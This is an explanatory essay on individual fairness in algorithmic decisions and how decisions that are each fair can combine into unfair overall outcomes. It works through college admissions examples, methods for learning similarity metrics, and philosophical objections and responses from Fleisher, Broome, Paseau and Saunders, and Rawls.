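# Individual Fairness When Several Decisions Are Combined into One Outcome

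## The rule that similar people should get similar chances

Individual fairness is a mathematical standard for decisions about people, such as admissions, loans, job interviews or the choice of which advertisement to show. A decision-maker meets the standard if any two people who are alike in the respects that matter for the decision have nearly the same chance of each outcome. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues introduced it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), a computer science paper usually cited as 2012, the year it appeared in conference proceedings.

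The paper deals with one decision-maker at a time, such as a university or a lender. But students usually apply to several universities, and a borrower whom one bank turns down can try another. Their outcomes depend on several decisions, and the overall result can be unfair even if each decision is fair. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) began the study of this problem. Composition here means combining several decisions into one system or one overall outcome.

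### An old maxim and what it leaves open

The idea behind the standard goes back at least to Plato and Aristotle, who both held that one should treat like cases alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), this was still the dominant view of equality when Rousseau wrote against social inequality in the 1750s. The maxim rules out very little by itself, because it requires equal treatment only for equals. Anyone who thought slaves or the poor were inferior by nature could accept it and still support social hierarchy.

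The dispute over COMPAS ran into the same difficulty. Many American states and localities use this program to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that it wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. In the program's defense, black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that both sides could appeal to the maxim. One could say that people equally likely to reoffend should get the same score, and the other that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend.

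Before anyone can test a decision against the rule that similar people should be treated similarly, someone has to say how similar two people are and what counts as treating them similarly.

### The definition

Dwork and colleagues express both the similarity of people and the similarity of their treatment as numbers. For people, they assume a similarity measure, D(u,v), which gives any two people u and v a number from 0 to 1. Zero means that the two do not differ at all for the task at hand, and 1 means that they differ as much as possible. Later papers often call this measure the task metric. Dwork and colleagues propose that it should ideally be public, and suggest that a regulator might impose it. For treatment, the decision-maker assigns each person a probability of each possible outcome, and a random draw with those probabilities settles what the person gets. The decision-maker is individually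 fair if, for every pair u and v, the distance between their two sets of probabilities is at most D(u,v). Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition with constant 1.

That still leaves the distance between two sets of probabilities. The usual choice is the total variation distance. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same outcomes,

d(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

where the sum runs over every outcome a. Suppose a college can admit an applicant, put her on a waiting list or reject her. Applicant u has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and applicant v has 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which add up to 0.4, and half of that is 0.2. The halving is there because probabilities sum to one: whatever u has in excess on some outcomes, v has in excess on others, and the plain sum counts the same surplus twice. The college treats this pair fairly if D(u,v) is 0.2 or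 more.

With only two outcomes the formula collapses. If u has a chance p of a yes and v has a chance q, their chances of a no are 1 − p and 1 − q, which differ by exactly as much as p and q do. Half of twice |p − q| is |p − q|. For yes/no decisions, then, the rule is simply that the gap between two people's chances may not exceed D(u,v). (Dwork and colleagues also give a version that limits the ratio of two chances.)

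The rule applies to every pair of people, so treating most pairs well cannot make up for breaking it with one. It limits how much two people's chances may differ, but it doesn't require them to differ or determine who should have the better chance. Dwork and colleagues imagine two advertisers who use the same measure of creditworthiness, one looking for customers with good credit and the other for customers with poor credit, and both can follow the rule.

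One result in the original paper applies to some decisions made in several steps. If the first step is individually fair and whoever acts next sees only its outcome, the final outcome is individually fair too. For example, an advertising network might sort visitors fairly into market segments, and a credit card company might then choose an offer based only on the segment. The result does not apply to a second college that reads the application itself, because that college uses information about the applicant beyond the first college's answer.

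### Why a fair rule has to involve chance

A fixed cutoff, which most people expect of a fair admissions rule, almost never satisfies this definition. Suppose a college admits everyone who scores 70 or more on a test, and let D be the difference between two applicants' scores divided by 100. An applicant with 70 has a chance of 1 and an applicant with 69 has a chance of 0. Their chances differ by 1, but the definition allows a difference of at most D, which is 0.01 for these two applicants.

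Moving the cutoff creates the same problem at the new cutoff. A fixed rule gives each person a chance of either 0 or 1, so it can treat two people differently only if D between them is 1, the maximum. Applicants with middling scores link the highest scorers to the lowest through pairs whose D is below 1, so a fixed rule that meets the requirement for every pair must give everyone the same answer. The exception is a measure under which any two people are either identical or maximally different. Dwork and Ilvento call such measures trivial and think them unlikely in practice.

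Random cut-offs avoid this problem. Two applicants receive different answers only if the cut-off falls between their scores. If the college draws it evenly from the whole range of 0 to 100, applicants with scores of 70 and 69 have chances of 70 and 69 per cent, which is exactly the gap that D permits. Randomising over only part of the range is not enough. If the college draws evenly between 40 and 90, applicants with 60 and 70 have chances of 40 and 60 per cent, a gap twice the distance between them.

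Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove a version of this for people who adapt to how they are judged, such as students who take up activities because they expect admissions officers to like them. Some applicants below a fixed cut-off will make the effort to reach it, while others very slightly further away will decide it isn't worth the effort, so the chance of success jumps from 0 to 1 between the two groups. Under mild conditions, some pair's chances will differ by more than the rule allows, however large a multiple of the distance between them it sets as the limit. A random cut-off satisfies the rule as long as no narrow band of cut-offs is too probable, and Zuo and Khalili compute which of the distributions that meet this condition makes the fewest errors.

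Everyone can share a single random draw. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, study a procedure that draws one number between 0 and 1 and accepts everyone whose chance is at least that number. Each person keeps the chance they had, and the probability that two people get different answers equals the difference between their chances. With separate draws, two applicants who each had a chance of 0.5 would get different answers half the time. However, the total number admitted varies more with a shared draw. If every applicant has a chance of 0.5, the college admits all of them or none.

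Deciding such things by lot may itself be unfair. Lecture slides from Duke University note that the rule is fair only before the draw, and that the result for a given person may be arbitrarily unfair. Wu and colleagues add that the same person may get different answers when judged twice under the same rule.

The best defence comes from the philosopher John Broome. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies his argument to algorithms. If two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, fairness calls for giving them equal chances of getting it. It would then be odd if a patient with only a slightly weaker claim deserved no chance at all. Broome therefore favours lotteries that give people with stronger claims better odds. Jain and colleagues note that lotteries have been used to allocate COVID-19 treatments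 and places in some public schools and medical schools.

Broome's argument fits individual fairness well, since on both views a small difference between people should not produce a total difference in their prospects. But it applies only to goods too scarce for everyone with a claim. A bank that could lend to every sound applicant faces no such shortage, so the case for using chance there has to rest on error, the other consideration that Jain and colleagues raise. Scores are uncertain estimates, and under a fixed rule a one-point difference can decide the outcome even though it may not reflect a real difference between applicants.

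### Finding a fair rule

Many rules satisfy the definition, and the decision-maker chooses among them according to its own interests. In Dwork and colleagues' method, the decision-maker assigns a loss to each combination of person and outcome, then finds the probabilities that minimize the average loss while satisfying one constraint for each pair of people. With 1,000 applicants, there are 499,500 pairs. Because the loss and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

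In an example with two applicants, u and v, D(u,v) is 0.4. The college wants to admit u and reject v, and it loses 1 if it rejects u and 1 if it admits v. If p and q are the chances of admission for u and v, its expected loss is (1 − p) + q, which equals 1 − (p − q). Without the fairness rule, the college would choose p = 1 and q = 0 and lose nothing. The rule limits the gap p − q to 0.4, so the expected loss is at least 0.6. The college can achieve that minimum with p = 1 and q = 0.6, or with p = 0.4 and q = 0. If it must also keep its average admission rate at 30 per cent, the only optimal choice is p = 0.5 and q = 0.1.

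The college in the example uses the full difference in chances that the rule allows. Dwork and Ilvento expect decision-makers to do the same for at least some pairs of people, because a wide gap lets them tell good candidates from bad ones.

They also show how to build a fair rule one person at a time. Suppose u and v already have chances of 0.5 and 0.1, and a new applicant x arrives, at distance 0.1 from u and 0.3 from v. The college would like to give x a chance of 0.1, but that is too far below u's, so it raises x's chance just enough, to 0.4, which is exactly as far above v's as the rule permits. Such a correction never breaks another constraint, provided D obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from u to v is never more than the distance from u to x plus the distance from x to v. So for any pair of people, some fair rule sets their chances as far apart as D allows.

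A rule that gives everyone the same chances always satisfies individual fairness, since every gap is zero. Fleisher (2021) objects in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that a system that advises a college to reject every applicant treats similar people similarly, yet the applicants who could have done well there have a legitimate complaint. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot serve as the definition of fairness. That seems right. In the linear program, the college avoids rejecting everyone because it wants good students, and the rule does not require it to want them. Individual fairness is better understood as a limit on how differently a decision-maker may treat people than as a full account of what it owes them.

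### The contrast with group fairness

Group fairness, the main alternative, compares averages between groups, such as acceptance rates or error rates by sex or race. It needs no similarity measure. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) says that individual fairness is less common in applied work because such a measure is hard to specify. But averages can hide how individuals within a group are treated. Dwork and colleagues mention firms that are audited on whether they interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest of them. Individual fairness allows unequal acceptance rates when the groups are far apart under D. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) point out in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* that bringing the rates together with a separate cut-off for each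 group means that people with the same score get different answers. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the two ideals do not conflict in principle, because the same egalitarian convictions can motivate both.

### From one college to three

The college in the earlier example gives u a chance of 0.5 and v a chance of 0.1, a gap of 0.4. D(u,v) is also 0.4, so the college is fair, but the gap is the largest the rule allows.

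Suppose both apply to three such colleges, each offering the same chances and deciding independently. An applicant presumably cares most about getting at least one acceptance, and the chance of that is 0.875 for u and 0.271 for v. The gap has grown to 0.604, about 50% more than the similarity measure allows, although every college has followed the rule and the two applicants are as alike as before. When do fair decisions combine into a fair outcome, and what can anyone do when they don't?

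## Choosing the measure of similarity

Each of the three colleges is fair only because D(u,v) is 0.4. Suppose that D is the difference in scores on an entrance test divided by 100, and that u scored 90 out of 100 and v scored 50. Now suppose that v's school offered no preparation for the test, and that a regulator credits such applicants with 15 points. (Some admissions offices do add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, as Dwork and colleagues mention.) The credit raises v's score to 65 and reduces D(u,v) to 0.25. The colleges' gap of 0.4 now breaks the rule, even though they have changed nothing.

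Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, considers two extreme choices of the distance D. If D is 0 for every pair, a college must give all applicants the same chance of admission. If D is 1 for any two different people, the rule forbids nothing, because two chances can't differ by more than 1.

| What counts as a difference | D(u,v) | Is a gap of 0.4 fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
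| Test scores, with 15 points added for v | 0.25 | No |
| Test scores alone | 0.40 | Yes, but only just |
| Anything that tells two people apart | 1 | Yes, like every other gap |

### Writing the measure down

The most direct way to get D is to write a formula. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose one. They point out that many institutions already use something close to a measure of similarity. Lenders have credit scores, and some colleges combine test scores with grades. A written formula is easy to check because anyone with two applicants' files can work out how far apart the applicants are.

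However, an existing score may leave out what matters for fairness. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a measure for health care could possibly start from AALIM, a project to help heart doctors find past patients with similar records. Fleisher doubts that a system built for diagnosis would contain the necessary moral judgements. Similar heart sounds may point to the same disease, but that similarity does not determine whether an insurer may charge two patients different premiums.

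Similarity is hardest to measure between people from different social groups. Dwork and colleagues think that machine learning could largely determine how similar two people in the same group are, but that comparing people across groups may take human insight. One of their proposals is to build a measure for the general population first, and then have people with the relevant knowledge match each member of a minority to a counterpart in that population.

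### Learning the measure from people's judgements

People can often recognise that two cases are alike even when they cannot give a formula for similarity. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, therefore shows how to build D from the answers of an arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the task well. In the basic version, there is one arbiter, or several who always agree, and the answers are consistent and do not change over time.

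The arbiter can fairly easily say whether applicant a is more like b or more like c, but will find it much harder to say how far apart a and b are on a scale from 0 to 1, and to keep such answers consistent over hundreds of pairs. Ilvento's method therefore uses many questions of the first kind and few of the second.

It also takes advantage of the fact that individual fairness only sets an upper limit on gaps. If the estimate of D is too low, a college that obeys it still obeys the true D. Only estimates that are too high are dangerous. To avoid them, Ilvento picks a reference person r and estimates the distance between x and y as |D(r,x) − D(r,y)|. By the triangle inequality, this is never more than D(x,y). The procedure runs as follows:

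1. Choose r and a margin of error α, such as 0.05.
2. Sort everyone by distance from r, using only easy questions ("Is r more like x or more like y?").
3. Ask the arbiter how far the first and the last person in the sorted list are from r.
4. If the two answers differ by more than α, cut the list in half and go back to step 3 with each half. Otherwise, assign the first person's distance to everyone in that stretch of the list.
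5. For any two people, take the difference between their assigned distances from r.

Sorting 1,000 applicants, who form 499,500 pairs, takes roughly 10,000 easy questions. The number of hard questions grows only in proportion to 1/α or to the logarithm of the number of applicants, whichever is larger. The rounding in step 4 can make an estimate too high by as much as α, but subtracting α from every estimate and replacing negative results with zero removes that risk.

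However, many estimates will be far too low. If u and v are both at distance 0.3 from r, the estimate for the pair is 0, although the true distance could be as much as 0.6. To address this, Ilvento repeats the procedure with several reference people and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. Low estimates keep the college within the rule but can increase its expected loss. In the earlier example with two applicants, that loss was at least 1 − D(u,v), so an estimate of 0.1 instead of 0.4 would raise the minimum from 0.6 to 0.9.

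Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, do without the hard questions and allow the arbiter to make mistakes. They assume that mistakes are more common when the call is close. If i is at distance d(i,j) from j and d(i,k) from k, the probability that the arbiter names k as the closer of the two is

exp(d(i,j)²) / (exp(d(i,j)²) + exp(d(i,k)²)).

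When the two distances are equal, the arbiter is equally likely to pick either person. It picks the right person 73 per cent of the time when the squared distances differ by 1, and 95 per cent of the time when they differ by 3.

The method represents each person as a list of numbers, x, and assumes that the distance between two people has the form √((xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ K (xᵢ − xⱼ)). The weights in the matrix K determine how much a difference in each trait matters and how differences in two traits add to or offset each other. To find K, the method first uses a ranking algorithm to get rough distances from the arbiter's answers, then fits K to those distances. It then adjusts K in small steps that make the arbiter's answers more probable. The rough start is necessary because small steps from an arbitrary starting point might not lead to the right weights quickly, or at all.

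Olson and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on real records about employment, credit card default and diabetes. For each data set they generated a "true" K at random, simulated an arbiter's answers from it, and used the method to estimate K from those answers. They then trained a neural network to be fair under the estimated measure and checked whether it was also fair under the true one. Their score compares the network's errors on real people with its errors on near-identical people chosen to make it fail. A score not much above 1 indicates fairness. For the credit card data the score was 0.998 under the estimated measure and 1.003 under the true one, and in all five settings reported in the main text the two scores differed by less than 1 per cent.

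So the method can recover a measure of this form if one exists. The experiment doesn't show whether people have such a measure in mind, because a simulated arbiter answered all the questions. The arbiter also answered a great many of them, about half of all possible questions, or some 840,000 for the 120 people in the artificial data. The resulting distances don't have to lie between 0 and 1, so someone would still have to decide how large a gap in chances each distance should permit.

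It may be easier to identify an unfair decision than to compare three people. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) mentions methods that need only someone who can spot violations of individual fairness, and says these methods learn the measure and enforce it at the same time.

### Starting from a few known pairs

Experts may have judged some pairs to be similar, but having them judge the rest would be too expensive. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) covers this case for networks, where links between people or documents carry additional information. Its system first trains a model to classify the members of the network, with a penalty for treating the known similar pairs differently. A second model then predicts which other pairs are similar, and the system adds the most probable ones to the list. It repeats both steps, 15 times in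 the main experiments.

A pair may be missing from the list because the two people are dissimilar or because the experts never compared them, and the second model has to allow for both possibilities. This model also tends to propose only people who already appear in the list. The system adds some random pairs to reach the others, but there is no particular reason to think that the people in a random pair are similar.

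Salganik and colleagues measured unfairness by adding up the squared difference in treatment for every pair, weighted by the pair's similarity. On the Coauthor network, the total was 32,624 for an ordinary model, 8,021 for a model with a penalty on the known pairs only, and 2,780 for the full system. Accuracy fell from 0.92 for the ordinary model to 0.88 with the penalty and 0.78 with the full system. On Pubmed, a citation network, the full system lowered the total only from 2,094 to 1,425, but accuracy hardly changed.

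A low total is not enough, because a model can reach it by treating everyone almost the same. One competing method reduced the Coauthor total to 21, but its accuracy was 0.46. The total can also improve while one pair is treated badly, which individual fairness does not allow. Here too, the researchers simulated the expert judgements by computing similarity from the members' recorded features. FairExpand therefore provides better evidence that similarity information can spread through a network than that the result matches what experts would say.

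### How large a gap to tolerate

D sets a separate limit for each pair of cases. Auditors often use a cruder standard, with a single tolerance for both how close two cases must be to count as similar and how far apart their results may be if they are. Any gap in results between similar cases that exceeds the tolerance is a violation.

Ding, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, found a serious problem with how developers set this number. Developers often derive it from the distances between cases that the system under audit computes internally. A system that places cases further apart then gets a looser tolerance and looks fairer, even if its predictions are just as uneven.

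On MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, the tolerances for four training methods ranged from 0.275 to 0.416. A gap of 0.4 would exceed the lowest tolerance by 0.125 but be within the highest. On eICU, another hospital database, Ding and colleagues ranked seven methods by how far, on average, their gaps exceeded each method's own tolerance. When they used a common tolerance instead, the method in last place moved to first.

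Ranking first under the common tolerance does not make it the fairest method. The top three scores were 0.300, 0.307 and 0.307, and these differences are about as large as the variation from one run to the next. The gaps are also unusual because they compare one patient's result on one task, such as predicted death, with another patient's result on a different task, such as length of stay. But the method's jump from last to first shows that the original ranking was unreliable, and rankings can be unreliable in the same way in any audit where the tolerance depends on the system under test.

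Ding and colleagues recommend choosing the tolerance once, from a reference set of pairs that reflects the intended idea of similarity, and applying it to every system. This makes comparisons between systems meaningful, but it doesn't show that the tolerance is right. They leave the choice of reference pairs to people who know the field.

### Objections to the definition

Fleisher's example of a college that rejects everyone already showed that a decision-maker can follow the rule and still be unfair. In another of Fleisher's examples, the makers of a program that predicts reoffending raise everyone's risk score by the same amount. The differences between people's scores stay the same, but everyone is now rated as more dangerous for no reason. Fleisher knows of no attempt to defend the definition against such cases and doubts that one could succeed. Following the rule is therefore at most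 a necessary condition of fairness.

Räz shows that the rule even allows targeted harm. Suppose an employer uses scores between 0 and 1 as chances of an interview, and the scores satisfy individual fairness. The employer leaves scores below 0.5 alone, reverses the order of those between 0.5 and 0.6, and lowers all higher scores by 0.2. An applicant with 0.6 drops to 0.4, below someone who had 0.5 and keeps it. No two scores are further apart than before, so the employer still follows the rule. If two groups have equal shares of members above 0.6, the group with more members between 0.5 and 0.6 loses more on average. This method can harm one group more than another only when their scores are distributed differently, but in practice they often are. Räz recommends combining individual fairness with group fairness and, where the order of applicants matters, with a requirement to preserve it.

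Fleisher's other three arguments concern D itself. One is that a measure learned from arbiters' judgements may inherit their biases. Psychologists have found that people have biases they are unaware of, including biases about race and gender. Researchers who rely on arbiters reply that errors cancel out across a large enough panel, but this is true only of random errors. If every member of a panel overestimates the distance between applicants from different neighbourhoods by 0.1, the average will too, and a college could then treat those applicants more differently than it should. Fleisher suggests checking the results with group fairness tests, which can reveal a bias that shows up only in the aggregate.

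A deeper objection is that nobody can construct D without first deciding what is fair. Fleisher compares two universities that both take race into account. One has learned from its past decisions to prefer white applicants, who do succeed more often there because racism on campus holds black students back. The other treats a black applicant with 1250 on the SAT, a standard admissions test, as similar to a white applicant with 1400, because the test may be biased and black applicants often have less access to preparation. Each university satisfies individual fairness under some choice of D. To say that only one of them uses race acceptably, we need a moral judgement that the definition doesn't supply. Fleisher concludes that a definition of fairness based on D is circular.

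I think of this as decisive against the claim to define fairness, though not against the rule's usefulness.

One reply, which Fleisher finds promising, is that D combines the moral judgements people have already made, and the rule applies them to every pair. The rule can catch real failures. Suppose a college agrees that family wealth is irrelevant, so D between a rich and a poor applicant with similar records is about 0.01. If its software, trained on past admissions, gives them chances of 0.9 and 0.7, the gap of 0.2 is about twenty times what the college's own judgement allows.

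Fleisher's last argument is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee is considering Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for a charity, Claire has won science competitions, and the committee cannot decide between them. Then Claire retakes the test and gets 1320. The committee prefers the new Claire to the old one, but it still cannot choose between her and Bridget. So Bridget and the old Claire were not equally good, because 20 points would then have broken the tie. Fleisher assumes that D between Bridget and either version of Claire must be about 0, since the committee cannot choose between them. By the triangle inequality, D between the two versions of Claire must then also be about 0, even though the committee prefers the new one.

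The weak point is the assumption that applicants are similar whenever a committee cannot rank them. A committee may be unable to rank two applicants because they are so different, and D is supposed to measure difference, not merit. If D is 0.3 between Bridget and either version of Claire, and 0.02 between the two versions, the contradiction disappears. But individual fairness then offers little protection for pairs like Bridget and Claire, because the college may give them chances that are 0.3 apart even though it cannot say which is the better applicant.

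Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that there is no principled way to choose D. If a machine learning program picks out the traits that best predict, say, loan repayment, someone has to check that the program is fair, and doing so by individual fairness would require another D. Several programs may also predict equally well from different traits and so produce different measures. Dwork and colleagues suggested giving people a say in how they are compared with others. Eva replies that a member of a minority who is optimistic about race relations might choose a measure that ignores racial bias, and a biased decision would then count as fair.

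Eva prefers to compare groups, using a criterion called base rate tracking. If 30 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another default on their loans, the groups' average risk scores should differ by 10 percentage points. This requires no measure of similarity between individuals. But if a lender swaps the scores of a reliable and an unreliable borrower in the same group, the averages stay the same. Eva concedes this but replies that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would detect many such swaps, and that individual fairness can't detect any until someone supplies D.

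However, a single swap among thousands of borrowers would barely change an error rate, and the reliable borrower would still have a complaint. Using base rates also requires someone to decide which groups to compare and what to count. Counting arrests, for instance, is different from counting crimes. Eva's criterion therefore still requires judgements, though fewer than D does.

### A measure open to dispute

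Dwork and colleagues thought that D would ideally capture the truth about how similar people are. In practice they expected to use society's best current approximation, and they wanted it to be public so that people could argue about it and improve it. This answers much of Eva's objection. Eva asks for a general procedure that would yield the right measure for every task, but public rules rarely come from such a procedure. For example, nobody can derive the right speed limit from first principles, but it is still useful to have one that everybody knows and can campaign to change.

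Applicants can challenge the 15 points in the example at the start of this section in the same way. Applicant v may think the credit is too small, and u may think it is unjustified. An admissions officer who reads files without a formula makes similar judgements, but neither applicant can see them. Publishing the measure helps less when it is hard to understand. With 20 traits, the matrix K in Olson and colleagues' method contains 210 separate weights, and few applicants could say which of them is wrong. A simple points system may reflect people's judgements less closely, but it is much easier to contest.

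Räz accepts that making such choices explicit is valuable, but asks why they have to take the form of distances. An institution could, for example, publish a ranking instead. A ranking, however, shows only who is ahead, not by how much, so it cannot limit the size of a gap. Without distances, there would be no basis for calling a gap of 0.4 at one college acceptable and a gap of 0.604 across three too large. Even with distances, someone must decide whether a measure made for one college's decision also suits the combined result.

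## Deciding which outcome must be fair, and who answers for it

Whether three fair colleges make an unfair system depends on which outcome we measure. If u has a 0.5 chance of an offer from each college and v has a 0.1 chance, their chances of at least one offer differ by 0.604, and their chances of two or more differ by 0.472. Both differences exceed the limit D(u,v), which is 0.4. Their chances of getting all three offers differ by only 0.124, which is within the limit.

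Dwork and Ilvento therefore begin by naming the "salient outcome", the result that matters to the people concerned. For college applicants, they propose admission to at least one college, because most of the benefit comes with the first offer. They treat home loans, legal representation and employment in the same way. A second job offer can help someone negotiate a better salary, but they think having a job at all matters most. Someone who disagrees could use the number of offers as the outcome. In the example, the total variation distance between u's and v's distributions would still be 0.604, because zero is the only number of offers that v is more likely to get than u.

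Defining the outcome as admission to at least one college treats all colleges as equally good, which Dwork and Ilvento do for simplicity. Where colleges differ in quality, the outcome can instead be admission to at least one of a comparable set. An offer is also of little use to a student who cannot afford to accept it. For many families, the outcome that matters is a place with enough financial aid, which depends on both the admission decision and the aid decision at every college.

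Applicants' own choices also make it harder to decide which outcome must be fair. Suppose u applies to three colleges and her twin, who is identical in every relevant respect (so D between them is 0), applies to only one. The twin's chance of a place is 0.5 and u's is 0.875. Few people would call this gap unfair if the twin wanted to go only to that college, but many would if she could not afford three application fees. So whoever chooses the outcome also has to say whether it is the chance of a place given a set of applications or the chance of getting a place at all.

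### A measure for the combined outcome

When all the decisions are for the same task, Dwork and Ilvento apply the same similarity measure, D, to the combined outcome. This is a sensible starting point because D describes how different u and v are as prospective students, and sending more applications does not change that. However, a regulator may have accepted a gap of 0.4 at one college partly because rejected applicants could try elsewhere. Having no place anywhere is much worse than missing one college, so the regulator could reasonably allow only a smaller gap in the overall outcome.

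The regulator should decide before it sees the results, whichever option it prefers. Otherwise it could look at the gap of 0.604, set the limit at 0.61 and declare the system fair.

Choosing which outcome must be fair is harder when the decisions are for different tasks. Suppose two applicants, Nora and Tom, have identical school records, and a college admits each with probability 0.5. Tom's family can pay the full cost, and Nora's can pay nothing. The aid office compares applicants by need. It gives Nora a sufficient grant with probability 0.6 and gives Tom none. If the two offices decide independently, Nora's chance of a place she can afford is 0.3, while Tom's is 0.5.

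The distance between Nora and Tom is 0 by the admissions office's measure, so this gap of 0.2 is unfair. They are at least 0.6 apart by the aid office's measure, so the gap is well within the limit. But the aid office puts them far apart so that it can help Nora more than Tom, and using that distance to excuse her worse overall chance would defeat its purpose. Dwork and Ilvento suggest using academic ability, or some other suitable measure, in such a case, and academic ability gives the more sensible answer here.

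Sometimes none of the decision-makers' measures of similarity is suitable for judging the combined outcome. Suppose a violinist and a mathematician both apply to a conservatory and an engineering school. The violinist's chances of admission are 0.6 at the conservatory and 0.1 at the engineering school, and the mathematician's are 0.1 and 0.3. Each school may be fair by its own measure, since the applicants differ a great deal in music and somewhat in mathematics. If the schools decide independently, the violinist has a 0.64 chance of at least one place and the mathematician has a 0.37 chance. Whether that gap is too large depends on how different they are as candidates for higher education in general. Neither school has any reason to measure that, though an education ministry might.

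### The case for judging each decision

Suppose the regulator defines the outcome as receiving at least one offer, keeps the limit at 0.4 and finds the gap of 0.604. It is not obvious which college v should complain to. Each can show that it followed the rule, and none can reasonably bring the gap within the limit by itself. If the third college rejected u outright, the gap would still be 0.479, because the other two already give u a chance of 0.75. If it left u's chance alone, it would have to raise v's from 0.1 to about 0.35, solely because of what the other colleges do. It may not even know where else v has applied.

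Broome's theory of fairness, which also underlies his defence of lotteries, helps to explain why the colleges might owe v nothing more. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, summarise it as the principle that people's claims to a good should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. A claim here is a duty that the distributor of the good owes to the person herself. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, stress that when the principle is applied to chances, it concerns the chances of actual individuals, as individual fairness does. But if fairness is a duty owed by a distributor, it requires one, and nobody distributes "a place at one college or more".

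Philosophers have argued about a close parallel, in which two debtors cannot pay in full. Each treats his creditors fairly by dividing what he has in proportion to what he owes them. *Fairness and Aggregation* (Paseau and Saunders, 2015) uses this case to show that fair distributions can add up to an unfair one.

| Debtor | Owes Ann | Owes Bob | Has left | Pays Ann | Pays Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
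| John | £80 | £40 | £60 | £40 | £20 |
| Jack | £40 | £80 | £90 | £30 | £60 |
| Total | £120 | £120 | £150 | £70 | £80 |

Ann and Bob have equal total claims, but Bob gets £10 more. A single debtor who owed each of them £120 and had £150 left would have paid them £75 each.

Changing the rule of division does not help. Paseau and Saunders prove that no rule based on the sums owed and the money available always gives creditors the same totals from separate debtors as from a merged one, except a rule that gives everyone nothing. Suppose a debtor has £60 and owes money only to Bob, so Ann gets nothing from him. He is then merged with a penniless debtor who owes Ann £80. The penniless debtor adds no money, so if merging makes no difference, Ann must still get nothing, despite her claim of £80. The same merged debtor would result if the one with £60 owed only Ann and the penniless one owed Bob,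 so by the same reasoning Bob must get nothing too.

Paseau and Saunders concluded that no theory of fairness worth having can avoid the problem. Wintein and Heilmann (2018), in *Theories of Fairness and Aggregation*, found an exception, a theory that starts from what each creditor would be sure of getting if the debtor paid everyone else first. Ann is sure of £20 from John and £10 from Jack, while Bob is sure of nothing from John and £50 from Jack. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives each of them that amount plus half of whatever is left over. Ann gets £65 in total and Bob £85, whether one applies the method to each debtor separately or to the sums of these figures.

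However, the totals agree only because the figures still record who owes what. If John and Jack really pooled their money, Ann and Bob would each be sure of £30 and receive £75. The Shapley value treats the unequal totals as fair, so it doesn't help someone who thinks that Ann and Bob should end up equal.

Wintein and Heilmann also deny that unequal totals are a problem. Suppose John borrowed £120 from Ann alone and has £30 left, while Jack borrowed £120 from Bob alone and has £60 left. Ann recovers a quarter of her money and Bob recovers half. They see nothing unfair in this, because Ann and Bob never had claims on the same money. Paseau and Saunders had pointed out that Broome's definition of a claim specifies who is owed a duty but not who owes it. Wintein and Heilmann reply that a claim is always to a particular good, so a claim to £80 of John's money and another to £40 of Jack's do not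 add up to a claim to £120 of a common fund.

The reply works better for debts than for colleges. Creditors with separate debtors do not compete with each other, whereas u and v compete at all three colleges, and the same difference between them counts against v each time. Still, on this account no college can owe v a fair chance of a place somewhere, because no single college can provide one. Courts often reason similarly, so a plaintiff with two independent claims, each too weak to succeed, will usually lose even if together they amount to a serious wrong.

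### The case for judging the whole

The best argument on the other side comes from John Rawls, whose theory of justice is about the "basic structure" of society. According to the Prindle Institute (2026), this structure consists of a political constitution, an independent judiciary, legally recognised forms of property, an economic structure and a family structure. Together, these institutions do much to determine what a person can expect from life.

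In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argues that many agreements, each fair when made, can gradually produce conditions in which later agreements are no longer fair. The parties cannot prevent this, because they cannot foresee how everyone's agreements will combine. Rawls therefore proposes a division of labour in which individuals and associations follow fairly simple rules in their own dealings, while institutions such as the tax system correct the overall result.

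The three colleges fit this pattern. Under the rule, v has a 73 per cent chance of getting no place, compared with 12.5 per cent for u, and no admissions officer sees the two numbers together. Auditing each college separately would miss the gap too. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2021) make a related criticism of the leading notions of algorithmic fairness, calling them "narrowly bracketed" because they cover only how people are treated within one algorithm.

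But Rawls's argument applies only when the combined outcome has a large effect on people's lives. Access to higher education, credit and employment plausibly qualify. If three cinemas each gave away free tickets by lottery, it would hardly matter whether people had a fair chance of winning at least one.

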